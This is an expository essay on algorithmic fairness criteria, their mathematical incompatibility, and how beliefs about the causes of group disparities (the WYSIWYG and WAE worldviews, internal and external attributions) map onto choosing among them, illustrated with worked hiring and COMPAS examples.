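# Individual and structural explanations of group disparities and the choice of algorithmic fairness criteria

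## The fairness criteria and the two explanations of group gaps

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or bail treat people fairly. Researchers have proposed many criteria for fairness, several of which usually cannot hold at the same time. Lam (2024) argues in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* that people choose among these criteria according to what they think causes the gaps between groups. People who attribute a gap to the conduct or ability of the group's members want the program to ignore group membership, while people who attribute it to social structures want equal outcomes across groups. Lam roughly identifies the first view with the political right and the second with the political left.

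### Five criteria

Each applicant belongs to a group G, determined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. An attribute is protected if law or morality limits unequal treatment based on it. X stands for the other information the program has about the applicant, D for the decision (1 if favourable, 0 if not), and Y for the outcome the program predicts, such as whether a borrower repays (1 if so, 0 if not). P(D = 1 | G = A) is the share of group A that gets the favourable decision.

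*Fairness through unawareness* is the simplest criterion. The decision may not use G:

D = f(X)

Unawareness restricts the inputs to a decision but doesn't guarantee anything about the outcomes. Two applicants with the same X get the same decision, whatever their group, but X may reveal the group. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls the rule ineffective because of redundant encodings, which are other features that a program can use to infer the protected attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a lender whose program has no race labels but learns that ZIP code predicts repayment. Where housing is segregated, ZIP code also predicts race, so the program may reject much the same people as it would have if race had been an input.

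*Individual fairness* requires that people who are similar for the task receive similar decisions. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put it as an inequality:

dist(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different applicants x and y are for the task, on a scale from 0 to 1. M(x) is the set of x's chances of each possible outcome under the program, and dist is the distance between two such sets. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points. Whether the program counts as fair therefore depends on d. Dwork and colleagues want d to be public and open to revision. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organization to propose it, and concede that in practice it will only be society's best current approximation. Some colleges add points to the test scores of disadvantaged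 applicants, which is also a choice of d. So individual fairness does not by itself favour either side of Lam's divide, although people often use the term as if it did.

*Demographic parity*, which some authors call statistical parity, requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group:

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

Statistical parity does not depend on Y, the record of who was really qualified. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, says this is why many legal and professional frameworks adopt it, since one can check it even when that record is unreliable. Critics object that, for the same reason, a bank could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other and still pass. Hardt and colleagues note that this can happen without any bad intent, when the bank has little data on one of the groups. Binns (2020),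 in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, describes how the complaint arises in practice. An employer adjusts a model that had favoured men, and a man who then misses out on an interview points to women with very similar qualifications who got one.

*Equalized odds*, the proposal of Hardt and colleagues, brings Y back in:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 1 and for y = 0

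With y = 1, equalized odds requires groups to have the same true positive rate, the share of qualified people the program selects. With y = 0, it requires them to have the same false positive rate, the share of unqualified people the program selects. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only equal true positive rates.

*Predictive parity* starts from the decision and asks how often it is right:

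P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines predictive parity as equal positive predictive value (PPV) across groups, meaning that among people predicted positive, the same share of each group turns out to have Y = 1. A stricter version also requires equal predictive value for negative predictions. Calibration applies to scores and requires that, among people with a given score, the same share of each group turns out to have Y = 1. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity once someone sets a cutoff, because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above it.

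### Two groups of 100 applicants

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job and, according to the records, 60 applicants in Group A and 40 in Group B are qualified. These shares, 60% and 40%, are the groups' base rates.

A perfect predictor selects exactly the 60 qualified applicants from Group A and the 40 from Group B. Its true positive rate is 1 and its false positive rate is 0 in both groups, and all its selections are right, so it meets equalized odds and predictive parity. It fails demographic parity because it selects 60% of Group A and 40% of Group B. Hardt and colleagues count this against demographic parity, since a predictor that merely reproduces the actual outcome can hardly be discriminatory. How persuasive their argument is depends on how far one trusts the recorded outcomes. With the same perfect information, an employer could achieve demographic parity by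 taking 50 people from each group, but would then turn away 10 qualified applicants from Group A and accept 10 unqualified ones from Group B.

Real predictors make mistakes. Take one with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified | 60 | 40 |
| Qualified and selected | 48 | 32 |
| Unqualified and selected | 8 | 12 |
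| All selected | 56 | 44 |
| Selections that are right | 86% | 73% |
| Rejections that are right | 73% | 86% |

Equalized odds holds by construction, since the predictor has the same error rates in both groups. Demographic parity fails, though by less than with the perfect predictor. Predictive parity also fails, but only because Group B has fewer qualified people, who are selected at the 80% rate, and more unqualified people, who are selected at the 20% rate. An employer who notices this failure has a reason to trust a selected applicant from Group A more than one from Group B.

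### Why the criteria collide

This arithmetic was behind a public dispute in 2016. The news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company that makes COMPAS, answered that a high-risk label was right about equally often for both groups. COMPAS does not use race, so it satisfied unawareness, but that did not resolve the dispute.

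Chouldechova went back to ProPublica's data and found both sides correct about the numbers. For any cutoff of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale the scores met predictive parity, and at those same cutoffs the error rates differed. One equation accounts for this. In a group with base rate p,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

where FPR is the false positive rate and FNR, the false negative rate, is 1 minus the true positive rate. The equation is only bookkeeping. A group of N people yields FPR × (1 − p)N false positives and (1 − FNR) × pN true positives, and the ratio of false to true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV by definition. For the imperfect predictor above it gives 1.5 × 1/6 × 0.8 = 0.2 in Group A and 2/3 × 3/8 × 0.8 = 0.2 in Group B.

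Now suppose the employer requires 80% of selections to be right in each group, while still finding 80% of the qualified people. That means 48 right and 12 wrong selections in Group A, and 32 right and 8 wrong in Group B. Predictive parity and equal opportunity both hold, but the false positive rate is 12 out of 40 in Group A, or 30%, and 8 out of 60 in Group B, or 13%. In hiring, this difference benefits the unqualified members of Group A. In the COMPAS case, a positive prediction is bad news, so the difference burdens the group with the higher base rate. The recorded reoffending rates among the 6,150 defendants in Chouldechova's data were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With those rates, equal PPV and equal false negative rates, the equation implies that the false positive rate must be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

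Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a companion result for scores. They ask for calibration within each group (of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% should turn out positive), for the same average score among the qualified members of both groups, and for the same average score among the unqualified members. The 60/40 example is enough to see the problem. Calibration forces a group's average score to equal its base rate. Write x for the average score of qualified people and y for that of unqualified people, the same in both groups. Then

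0.6x + 0.4y = 0.6 (Group A)

0.4x + 0.6y = 0.4 (Group B)

and the only solution is x = 1, y = 0, which is perfect prediction. With equal base rates the two equations would be one and the same, and many solutions would exist, including the useless one where everybody gets an identical score. There is no other way out. Near misses do not help much either, because Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score which comes close to meeting all three conditions must come close to perfect prediction or to equal base rates. It makes no difference whether a program or a human judge hands out the scores.

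*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates Chouldechova's result with the same two exceptions, equal base rates or a perfect classifier. It adds a simulation of 20,000 people with base rates of 50% and 30%, in which the gap in error rates does not close at any cutoff. If predictive parity requires only equal PPV, the second exception also includes some imperfect classifiers. An employer who selects 80% of the qualified applicants in each group and no unqualified ones has a PPV of 100% and identical error rates in both groups. The groups still differ in the share of rejections that are mistakes, which is 12 out of 52 in Group A and 8 out of 68 in Group B. The stricter version of predictive parity requires this share to be equal too, so its second exception is limited to a perfect classifier.

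Bargh also traces the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds to unequal base rates. A group's selection rate is TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where TPR is the true positive rate. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 percentage points (56% versus 44%). The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the program selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate.

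The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Green and Hu's objection that calling the conflict between statistical criteria in these proofs an "impossibility of fairness" confuses the statistics with fairness itself. Their objection to the word "fairness" has merit, but the employer still has to adopt some rule, and when base rates differ, almost any useful rule will violate a criterion that someone can cite in good faith.

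### Internal and external explanations

In the proofs, the 60 and the 40 are given. Whether a decision-maker should also take them as given depends on where they came from, and Lam draws on psychology to address this question.

Attribution theory is the study of how people explain events in everyday life. Fritz Heider, who proposed it in a 1958 book, liked problems that one can think through from "the ordinary experience of everyday life" (quoted in Malle and Ickes, 2000, *Fritz Heider*). The theory's basic distinction is between internal causes, which lie in the person, and external causes, which lie in the situation. Lam gives the example of a student who does badly in an exam. If the explanation is internal, the student was lazy and should have studied more, so the student is to blame and the test was fair. If the explanation is external, the exam was too hard or the teaching was poor,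 so the professor is to blame and the test was unfair. Lam concludes that whether one judges an outcome unfair depends only on whether one attributes it to internal or external causes.

Harold Kelley suggested in 1967 that people explain an outcome by looking at what it varies with. If the whole class failed an exam, the likely cause is the exam. If only one student failed, and that student also fails other subjects term after term, the likely cause is the student. This method is sensible for exams but doesn't help much with gaps between groups, because members of two groups may differ in their schools, neighbourhoods, treatment by employers and habits all at once, and the outcome varies with all of these.

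Lam also draws on Julian Rotter's locus of control, the degree to which people believe they control what happens in their own lives. This is related to how people explain group disparities, but the two should not be treated as the same. A woman may be convinced that she made her own career and still think that discrimination explains why so few women have one like it.

Bernard Weiner's version of attribution theory causes more difficulty for Lam's shortcut. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, classifies perceived causes by locus (internal or external), stability, and controllability. Weiner's *The Contributions of an Attribution Approach to Emotion and Motivation* identifies ability and effort as the causes people cite most for success and failure. Both are internal, but a student can control only effort. In Weiner's model of helping, people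 feel anger at someone whose trouble had a controllable cause and pity when the cause was uncontrollable, and pity makes them readier to help. Reisenzein (2014) reports that 39 studies with nearly 8,000 participants had tested this model by 2004 and mostly supported it. If that is right, attributing a failure to an internal cause amounts to blame when the cause is laziness but not when it is lack of talent.

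Lam cites five books on the political dispute, two of which argue for the internal explanation. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2019), the economist Thomas Sowell denies that outcomes would be equal if nobody discriminated. He argues that success at most things requires several prerequisites, so modest differences in any of them can produce large gaps, and that gaps appear even between siblings raised in the same home. Groups also differ in average age, in where they live and in skills built up over generations. He concludes that a gap alone is not evidence of bias. Heather Mac Donald, in *When Race Trumps Merit* (2023), argues that differences in academic preparation explain why some groups are underrepresented in medicine and science, and that institutions that lower their standards in response do damage without addressing the cause.

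On the external side, the economist Glenn Loury, in *The Anatomy of Racial Inequality* (2002), describes how a stereotype can be self-fulfilling. An employer who expects little of Black workers dismisses them at the first mistake, so they have less reason to exert themselves, and the employer sees the expectation confirmed. The philosopher Charles Mills, in *The Racial Contract* (1997), holds that modern Western states grew out of a tacit agreement among white people to treat everyone else as less than full persons, so racial inequality is how the system was meant to work. Ibram X. Kendi's history *Stamped from the Beginning* (2016) argues that discriminatory policies came first and racist ideas followed to justify them. Kendi reasons that if racial groups are equal as groups, disparities between them must come from discrimination. Sowell rejects this inference, and he and Kendi could disagree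 about it even if they agreed on every figure in a data set.

### What the two labels cover

Loury's employer example shows that the labels "internal" and "external" are imprecise. The workers' conduct really differs, which sounds internal, but the employer's belief produced the difference, which sounds external. Lam accepts that internal and external causes can reinforce each other in this way. Even without such loops, each label covers several beliefs that have little in common.

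An internal explanation may refer to choice, such as how long people study, which occupation they enter, or whether they move for work. It may refer to culture, meaning the habits and expectations that families and neighbourhoods hand down, as much of Sowell's case does. Or it may refer to innate traits, meaning inborn average differences between groups, which neither Sowell's argument nor Mac Donald's requires. In Weiner's terms, choice is controllable and innate traits are not. Culture is harder to classify, because it is internal to the group but children don't choose it. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) cites the economist John Roemer, who would hold people to account for their effort and choices but not for the circumstances of their birth. Roemer suggests that much of the disagreement is about the age at which the playing field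 should be level. A school record may count as effort to someone who would level it at birth, and as circumstance to someone who would level it at 18.

External explanations differ in a way that matters more for a program, since they disagree about whether the data are wrong.

One external explanation is biased measurement. Decision-makers try to assess constructs such as ability, reliability and criminality, which nobody can observe directly. They have to use stand-ins, which may be worse measures for one group than for another. Friedler and colleagues cite research showing that verbal questions in the SAT, the US college admissions test, function differently for African-American test-takers, which casts doubt on whether the scores validly measure their ability. Arrest records have the same weakness because they reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes.

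Present discrimination is a different explanation. Lam cites an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which hiring managers treated applicants with Black-sounding names worse than applicants with white-sounding names, although their résumés were the same. The disparity came from the managers' decisions, not from the applicants' qualifications on paper. But such decisions also become part of the data used to make later ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the hypothetical example of managers who judge women unreliable for absences that they overlook in men. A program that learns from those managers' references reproduces their bias as if it were a fact about the women.

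Another explanation is unequal upbringing. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) distinguish a person's innate potential, the abilities the person actually develops, and the abilities that show up in measurement. They use "life's bias" for the inequalities that arise between potential and developed ability through family, schools, connections and stereotypes. They separate this from measurement bias, which enters only when abilities are measured, and at this stage they leave open whether all of life's bias is unjust. In the example, if the gap comes from a flawed test, Group B might have 60 qualified people, 20 of whom the record missed. If it comes from bad schools, the record is accurate. In that case 40 people in Group B can do the job today, and more could have done it had they gone to other schools.

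## How an assumption about the data leads to a criterion

In the hiring example, the employer sees only a record of 60 qualified applicants in Group A and 40 in Group B, which could result from a flawed test or from bad schools. Any rule for using the record depends on an assumption about how it relates to the applicants' actual abilities. Friedler and colleagues worked out which kind of rule goes with which assumption. Lam's argument needs a similar step to get from a belief about a gap to a fairness criterion.

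### Three spaces

Friedler and colleagues treat a decision as a path through three spaces. Each space is a set of people or results with a distance between each pair. The *construct space* contains the qualities a decision-maker would like to use, and two people are close in it if they are really alike for the task. The *observed space* contains measurements of those people. The *decision space* contains the results, which may be a yes or no, or a score such as predicted performance.

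The paper's running example is college admissions. A college might want students with grit, roughly the ability to pursue a goal with passion and perseverance. Nobody can observe grit, so researchers ask people to rate themselves in surveys. Grit belongs to the construct space, the survey score to the observed space and the offer of a place to the decision space. The paper also pairs intelligence with IQ, knowledge of a job with years of experience, and propensity to commit crime with a family history of crime. Years of experience probably indicate something about an applicant's knowledge of the job, but a family history of crime is a much weaker guide to a defendant's propensity to commit it.

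Friedler and colleagues define fairness as giving people who are close in the construct space decisions that are close in the decision space. This is the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, with similarity in the construct space as the measure d. Nobody can directly check whether a program meets this definition, because the construct space is not observed and the program works only with the observed space and the decision space.

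To describe bias against groups, Friedler and colleagues compare how much a step on the path from construct to decision distorts distances between groups with how much it distorts distances within each group. A test that takes ten points off everyone's score leaves these distances unchanged. A test that takes ten points off only Group B's scores moves the groups relative to each other but keeps the order within each group. The ratio of between-group to within-group distortion is the *group skew*, and high skew between the construct space and the observed space is *structural bias*. Random errors that affect both groups alike matter less, because ordinary statistical methods for noisy data can handle them. If the skew is low over the whole path, Friedler and colleagues call the process non-discriminatory. Because group skew compares whole groups and does not track individuals, a college could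 shuffle its decisions at random within each group without changing the skew, even though its best applicants might lose their places.

### Two assumptions about the construct

Since nobody can observe the construct space, a decision-maker has to assume something about it. Under What You See Is What You Get (WYSIWYG), the construct and observed spaces are essentially the same, so measurement changes the distance between any two people by no more than a small amount, such as 0.01. For a college, this means some combination of school grades and SAT scores correctly compares applicants' real ability. Under We're All Equal (WAE), the groups are essentially the same in the construct space even if their measurements differ, though individuals may still differ by any amount.

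The two assumptions can both hold, if the groups are equal and the records show it, or both fail, if the records exaggerate a real difference. Friedler and colleagues point out that structural bias can add to true differences, but that people who suspect such bias will often assume WAE anyway because they know so little about the construct space. That lack of knowledge is a weak reason to believe that the groups are exactly equal.

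The admissions example shows how a college might arrive at either assumption. A college that wants high achievers at the time of admission adopts WYSIWYG if it trusts the scores, and WAE if it thinks group differences in the scores come from, say, culturally loaded exam questions. A college that wants innate potential faces the same choice about applicants' qualities at birth. Another college may want admissions to serve as a social equalizer, so that applicants from different class backgrounds get in at about the same rate. It adopts WAE because it has decided to treat applicants as if their backgrounds had been equal.

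The equalizing college adopts WAE as a policy, so no test result could refute it. Friedler and colleagues allow this reading, in which a difference in achievement may be real but should not count if it comes from something like the quality of the local school. They put both readings under one axiom because they consider the motivation "mathematically irrelevant", but it matters to the employer. Suppose the employer assumes WAE and hires 50 people from each group, including ten from Group B whom the record lists as unqualified. If the test missed 20 qualified people in Group B, about three of those ten hires can do the job even if the employer picked them at random. If the schools were bad and the record is accurate, none of the ten can do it yet, and the employer will have to train them.

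### What each assumption guarantees

Under WYSIWYG, individual fairness can be achieved. Suppose two applicants are 0.05 apart in real ability. If measurement changes distances by at most 0.01, and the program changes them by at most another 0.02, the decisions about the two applicants can be at most 0.08 apart. This is the idea behind Theorem 4.1 of Friedler and colleagues. Without WYSIWYG, measurement may distort distances a great deal, so a program that treats similar records alike may treat similar people very differently.

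Theorem 4.2 shows that much of this guarantee fails when the decision is a plain yes or no. Any college that admits some applicants and rejects others has to draw a line somewhere, and applicants just above and just below it get opposite decisions despite being almost identical. Better data does not help, because the line itself causes the problem. The argument requires applicants close together on both sides of the line, which a large pool will nearly always have. A lottery in which the chance of a place rises gradually with ability can avoid the problem, which is why Dwork and colleagues stated their criterion in terms of chances. Most employers and judges don't hold lotteries, so for them the guarantee applies to the score but not to the decision made at the cutoff.

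Theorem 4.3 is the counterpart for WAE. A group fairness mechanism is a rule that gives every group about the same distribution of decisions, which for yes-or-no decisions means demographic parity. If the groups coincide in the construct space, as they do under WAE, and also in the decision space, then the path as a whole has not moved them apart, however biased the measurements in between. People who distrust the data have good reason to like this result. But it follows almost directly from assuming that the groups are equal and requiring that their decisions be equal too.

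Either kind of rule can be unfair when its assumption is false. Suppose 55 people in Group A and 45 in Group B are qualified, but biased records show 60 and 40. A rule that follows the records selects 60 and 40, reproducing the bias. A rule that equalizes the groups selects 50 from each, leaving out at least five qualified people in Group A. Friedler and colleagues conclude that a decision-maker has to choose an assumption explicitly before choosing a mechanism.

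### Disparity amplification

Their theorems cover individual fairness and demographic parity but not equalized odds or predictive parity, the two criteria at the centre of the COMPAS dispute. Yeom and Tschantz (2021) addressed those two in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, keeping the three spaces but replacing most of the geometry with simple percentages.

Let Y′ be the construct, so that Y′ = 1 if an applicant is really qualified, while Y remains the recorded outcome and D the decision. WYSIWYG then means Y′ = Y, and WAE means that Y′ is statistically independent of the group. A program shows *disparity amplification* if

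|P(D = 1 | G = A) − P(D = 1 | G = B)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | G = A) − P(Y′ = 1 | G = B)|

The gap in selection rates is larger than the gap in real qualification. A true difference between groups can justify an equally large difference in decisions, but not a larger one.

Yeom and Tschantz also define *construct accuracy*, the share of decisions that match Y′. They compute it for each group separately and average the results, so a program cannot raise its score by serving the larger group well and the smaller one badly. A program with 100% construct accuracy is *construct optimal*.

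An assumption "motivates" a criterion, in their sense, if two conditions hold under that assumption. First, every program that meets the criterion avoids disparity amplification, so the criterion doesn't allow the discrimination it should stop. Second, every construct-optimal program meets the criterion, so the criterion doesn't rule out a program that makes no mistakes.

WAE motivates demographic parity (Theorem 1). Demographic parity avoids amplification under any assumption, because it makes the selection gap zero, which cannot exceed the true gap. It needs WAE to pass the other test, that a perfect program satisfies the criterion. A perfect program copies Y′, so it selects from the groups at equal rates if they have equal rates of Y′, as WAE assumes. Under WAE, demographic parity is also the only way to avoid amplification, because the true gap is zero and any nonzero selection gap exceeds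 it.

If WAE is false, demographic parity lowers the maximum construct accuracy by half the true gap between the groups (Theorem 2). If the 60/40 record is accurate, selecting 50 applicants from each group means at least ten mistakes in each, and selecting 60 means at least 20 in Group B, even with none in Group A. Whatever number the employer selects from each group, there are at least 20 errors among the 200 applicants, so construct accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

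This cap applies to an employer with perfect information and gives little indication of how much accuracy any other employer would lose. The imperfect predictor of the previous section correctly classifies 80% of the applicants in each group, which is well below the cap. If its owner dropped six selected people from Group A and added six rejected people from Group B, all chosen at random, selections would move from 56 and 44 to 50 and 50, and accuracy would fall to about 76%.

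WYSIWYG motivates equalized odds (Theorem 4). Under equalized odds, as the previous section showed, the selection gap equals (TPR − FPR) times the gap in recorded base rates. That factor is never more than 1, so the selection gap is never larger than the recorded gap, which under WYSIWYG is the true gap. A program that makes no errors also satisfies equalized odds, because its error rates are zero in both groups.

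Without the WYSIWYG assumption, equal recorded error rates no longer guarantee that a predictor avoids amplifying a disparity (Theorem 5). If Group B really has 60 qualified people but the record missed 20 of them, the true gap is zero, so the imperfect predictor's 12-point selection gap is amplification even though its recorded error rates match across groups.

Researchers now use these pairings by convention. *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness* (2024), for instance, treats demographic parity metrics as measures of the WAE perspective and equalized odds metrics as measures of WYSIWYG. In the proofs, however, demographic parity is necessary for avoiding amplification under WAE, while equalized odds is sufficient but not necessary under WYSIWYG, because an employer could instead cap the selection gap at 20 points, and that rule would also pass both tests. Friedler and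 colleagues pair WYSIWYG with individual fairness instead, and Binns pairs it with calibration. This literature therefore offers three criteria to someone who trusts the records, but only one to someone who distrusts them and believes the groups are equal.

Fairness through unawareness, the rule Lam expects from people who favour internal explanations, is not among the three. Friedler and colleagues place a similar rule under WYSIWYG. It forbids decisions to change when only the protected attribute changes, because it assumes the rest of the data is correct. But they don't prove that this rule guarantees anything, and it would fail Yeom and Tschantz's first test because stand-ins for race, such as ZIP code, can still produce almost any gap. Equalized odds also tends to conflict with unawareness. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance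 Prediction*, note that meeting it usually takes different cutoffs for different groups, so the program needs each person's group to make a decision.

### Predictive parity and calibration

Northpointe defended COMPAS by appealing to predictive parity. That defence fails Yeom and Tschantz's tests whichever assumption one makes, because predictive parity permits almost any gap between groups (Theorem 6).

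In the 60/40 example, suppose the employer selects all 100 applicants from Group A, of whom 60 are qualified, and only five from Group B, of whom three are qualified. The positive predictive value is 60% in both groups, even though the selection rates differ by 95 percentage points.

Yeom and Tschantz prove the result for the stricter version, which also requires rejections to be right equally often in both groups. Their program selects or rejects people almost entirely by group, with a few exceptions so that both groups contain some selections and some rejections. For example, it can select 99% of Group A and 1% of Group B in such a way that, in both groups, about 60% of those selected and about 40% of those rejected are qualified. If the records are accurate, any program that meets the stricter version must have a selection gap at least as large as the gap in the records.

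Calibration does somewhat better (Theorem 7). The average calibrated score in each group equals that group's base rate, so under WYSIWYG the average scores differ by exactly the true gap. But a cutoff on calibrated scores can still select people from equally qualified groups at very different rates. Suppose two groups of 100 each contain 50 qualified people. Everyone in the first group scores 0.50. In the second group, two unqualified people score 0 and the other 98, including all 50 qualified people, score 0.51. Both sets of scores are calibrated, to within rounding, but a cutoff of 0.505 selects nobody from the first group and 98 people from the second.

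Yeom and Tschantz constructed these examples as worst cases. COMPAS did not simply report race, and a real score that meets predictive parity may have a modest gap. The examples prove that predictive parity alone does not protect against amplification, but they do not prove that programs meeting it are discriminatory. An earlier version of the work, *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (2018), left out calibration. Both versions leave open whether some other idea of discrimination, combined with some other assumption, would motivate predictive parity.

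### If the groups were equal

The criteria in the previous section conflict because base rates differ, but under WAE the true base rates are equal. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, argue that the conflict can therefore disappear. Their causal counterpart to WAE is a "fictitious and normatively desired" world in which the protected attribute has no effect on the outcome, either directly or through other features such as a loan applicant's debt. A program trained on data from that world meets demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity at once. It also avoids the usual loss of accuracy, if one measures accuracy against outcomes in that world.

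Since nobody has data from such a world, Leininger and colleagues estimate what each person's features and outcome would have been in it and train the program on the estimates. They tried this on simulated data and on US mortgage records, and report that the adjusted data satisfied the competing criteria together without a loss of performance. The simulations are the better test because the researchers know the fair world they are trying to recover. With the mortgage records, agreement among the criteria shows that the adjustment made the groups alike, but not that they would have been alike in a fair world. A lender also still collects repayments in the actual world, not the estimated one. Leininger and colleagues say that equal base rates can be justified as a standard if one assumes that the real differences come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection, which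 is a strong version of the external explanation.

### When part of the gap is real

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither WAE nor WYSIWYG is likely to hold in practice. They propose a range of assumptions in between, which they call the *α-hybrid* worldview. A fraction α of the recorded gap is real, where α lies between 0 and 1:

true gap = α × recorded gap

The matching criterion, the α-disparity test, requires the selection gap to be no larger than α times the recorded gap. It passes both tests because the true gap is assumed to equal α times the recorded gap. Any program that meets the criterion therefore has a selection gap no larger than the true gap, and a perfect program meets it because its selection gap equals the true gap.

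If the recorded gap is 20 points and α = 0.5, the employer's selection gap can be up to ten points, for instance 55 people from Group A and 45 from Group B. The test becomes demographic parity at α = 0 and permits the full 20-point gap at α = 1. At α = 1 it is looser than equalized odds because it limits only the overall gap, not the error rates within each group. The table applies each rule to the hiring example and compares the resulting gap with three possible values of the true gap.

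| How the employer selects | From A | From B | Gap | True gap 20 (α = 1) | True gap 10 (α = 0.5) | True gap 0 (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 60 | 40 | 20 | Within it | Amplifies | Amplifies |
| Equalized odds, imperfect predictor | 56 | 44 | 12 | Within it | Amplifies | Amplifies |
| α-disparity test at 0.5 | 55 | 45 | 10 | Within it | Within it | Amplifies |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 0 | Within it | Within it | Within it |
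| Equal predictive value, extreme case | 100 | 5 | 95 | Amplifies | Amplifies | Amplifies |

Demographic parity looks safest here only because the table leaves out accuracy. Too low an α reduces accuracy and too high an α allows amplification, and Yeom and Tschantz leave the choice of value to "social research and public dialogue". Restricting α to the range from 0 to 1 also excludes the possibility that the records understate a gap, as they would if Group B's test scores were too high.

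The hybrid assumption is useful mainly because it lets people who disagree about how much of a gap discrimination explains use the same fairness criterion. They can then argue about the value of α, such as whether it is 0.3 or 0.8.

For some kinds of bias, the employer may not need α at all. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) considers training data in which qualified members of Group B are too few, or in which many of them are labeled "unqualified". It proves that a program that minimizes errors on such data, subject to equal opportunity (equal true positive rates), can still be the most accurate program for the uncorrupted data. The proof assumes, among other things, that the labels are not too noisy and that Group A is large. Demographic parity and equalized odds do not recover the most accurate program under such broad conditions.

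True positive rates might still be equal across groups when measured on bad records. Suppose Group B has 50 qualified people, but the test missed ten of them at random, so the record shows 40. A program that selects 80% of the truly qualified people in each group will also select about 80% of those 40, because they are a random sample of the 50. It therefore correctly passes equal opportunity on the biased record. If it also selects 20% of the truly unqualified people in each group, it takes 56 people from Group A and 50 from Group B, so it fails demographic parity. It also fails equalized odds on the record, because eight of the ten missed people are selected and count as false positives. This raises Group B's recorded false positive rate to 30%, compared with 20% in Group A.

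A person may believe that the records are biased against Group B without believing that the groups are equal, so an external explanation doesn't by itself lead to demographic parity. Equal opportunity alone isn't enough either. It would allow the employer to hire every unqualified person in Group A and none in Group B, so the result depends on the program also being optimized for accuracy. And if the test had missed a particular kind of applicant, such as people from poor schools, the 40 would no longer be a random sample.

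### What the proofs take for granted

All of Yeom and Tschantz's results depend on treating disparity amplification as the wrong to avoid, but it is a narrow kind of wrong. Suppose half of each group is qualified, and a program is right about everybody in Group A and wrong about everybody in Group B. It selects half of each group, so there is no amplification, though the members of Group B have good reason to complain. The definition also ignores which group is selected at the higher rate. An employer who hired exactly the unqualified applicants in the 60/40 example would take 40 people from Group A and 60 from Group B. The selection gap would be 20 points, no larger than the true gap. Even equalized odds would hold, since the employer would reject every qualified applicant and hire every unqualified one in both groups. Only the separate accuracy requirement rules this out.

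Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge such limits. They describe their criteria as neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness, and allow that amplifying a disparity in favour of an oppressed group may be fair when the aim is to correct a historical wrong. Their framework also cannot express the aim of adequately representing a group, because representation is not a quality of any individual. Critics raise further moral objections to each of these rules. Yeom and Tschantz recommend using the tests as diagnostics and investigating any program that fails one. They offer no method for forcing a program to pass, because they think that would treat the symptom rather than the cause.

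The proofs also depend on a construct that nobody can observe. For bail, the construct might be whether a released defendant commits a crime, but the records show only rearrests. Nobody can calculate from those records alone how much of a gap between groups reflects a real difference in crime. An employer or a court therefore cannot test for disparity amplification directly, and Yeom and Tschantz claim only that the idea helps to sort testable criteria.

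Someone also has to choose the construct, and that choice can determine the criterion before any question of bias comes up. Dunkelau and Duong applied both frameworks to programs that predict which university students need extra help. They accept that grading is biased but still argue for WYSIWYG, and hence for equalized odds, because a student's final grade average follows from the grades already on file, whether or not those grades were fair. The argument works if the construct is the final average. A university that wanted to know what its students had learned would need a different construct, and biased grading would then be a reason to reject WYSIWYG.

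## How the criteria have been placed on the political spectrum

Friedler and colleagues, like Yeom and Tschantz, connect assumptions about data to fairness criteria without mentioning politics. Lam makes the connection to politics using causal graphs, a notation the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed for reasoning about cause and effect.

### Lam's causal graph

In a causal graph, an arrow from one variable to another means the first directly affects the second. If race affects schooling and schooling affects income, race has an *indirect effect* on income, with schooling as the *mediator*. If employers pay equally educated people differently because of their race, race also has a *direct effect*. Lam adds the two to get the *total effect*.

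Lam uses the same graph for hiring, lending, admissions and several other kinds of decision:

G → W → X → D → Y, with a further arrow W → Y

G is the protected attribute (Lam writes A). W is merit, meaning qualifications for an employer or creditworthiness for a lender. Merit is the construct from the previous section, so nobody observes it. The program instead uses data X, such as education and experience or income and credit history. D is the decision, and Y is the later outcome, such as a default on the loan. Merit affects Y because creditworthy borrowers repay more often, and the decision affects Y because only people who get a loan can default on it. The arrows in such a graph cannot form a loop, so Lam uses a different kind of diagram for effects that build up over time.

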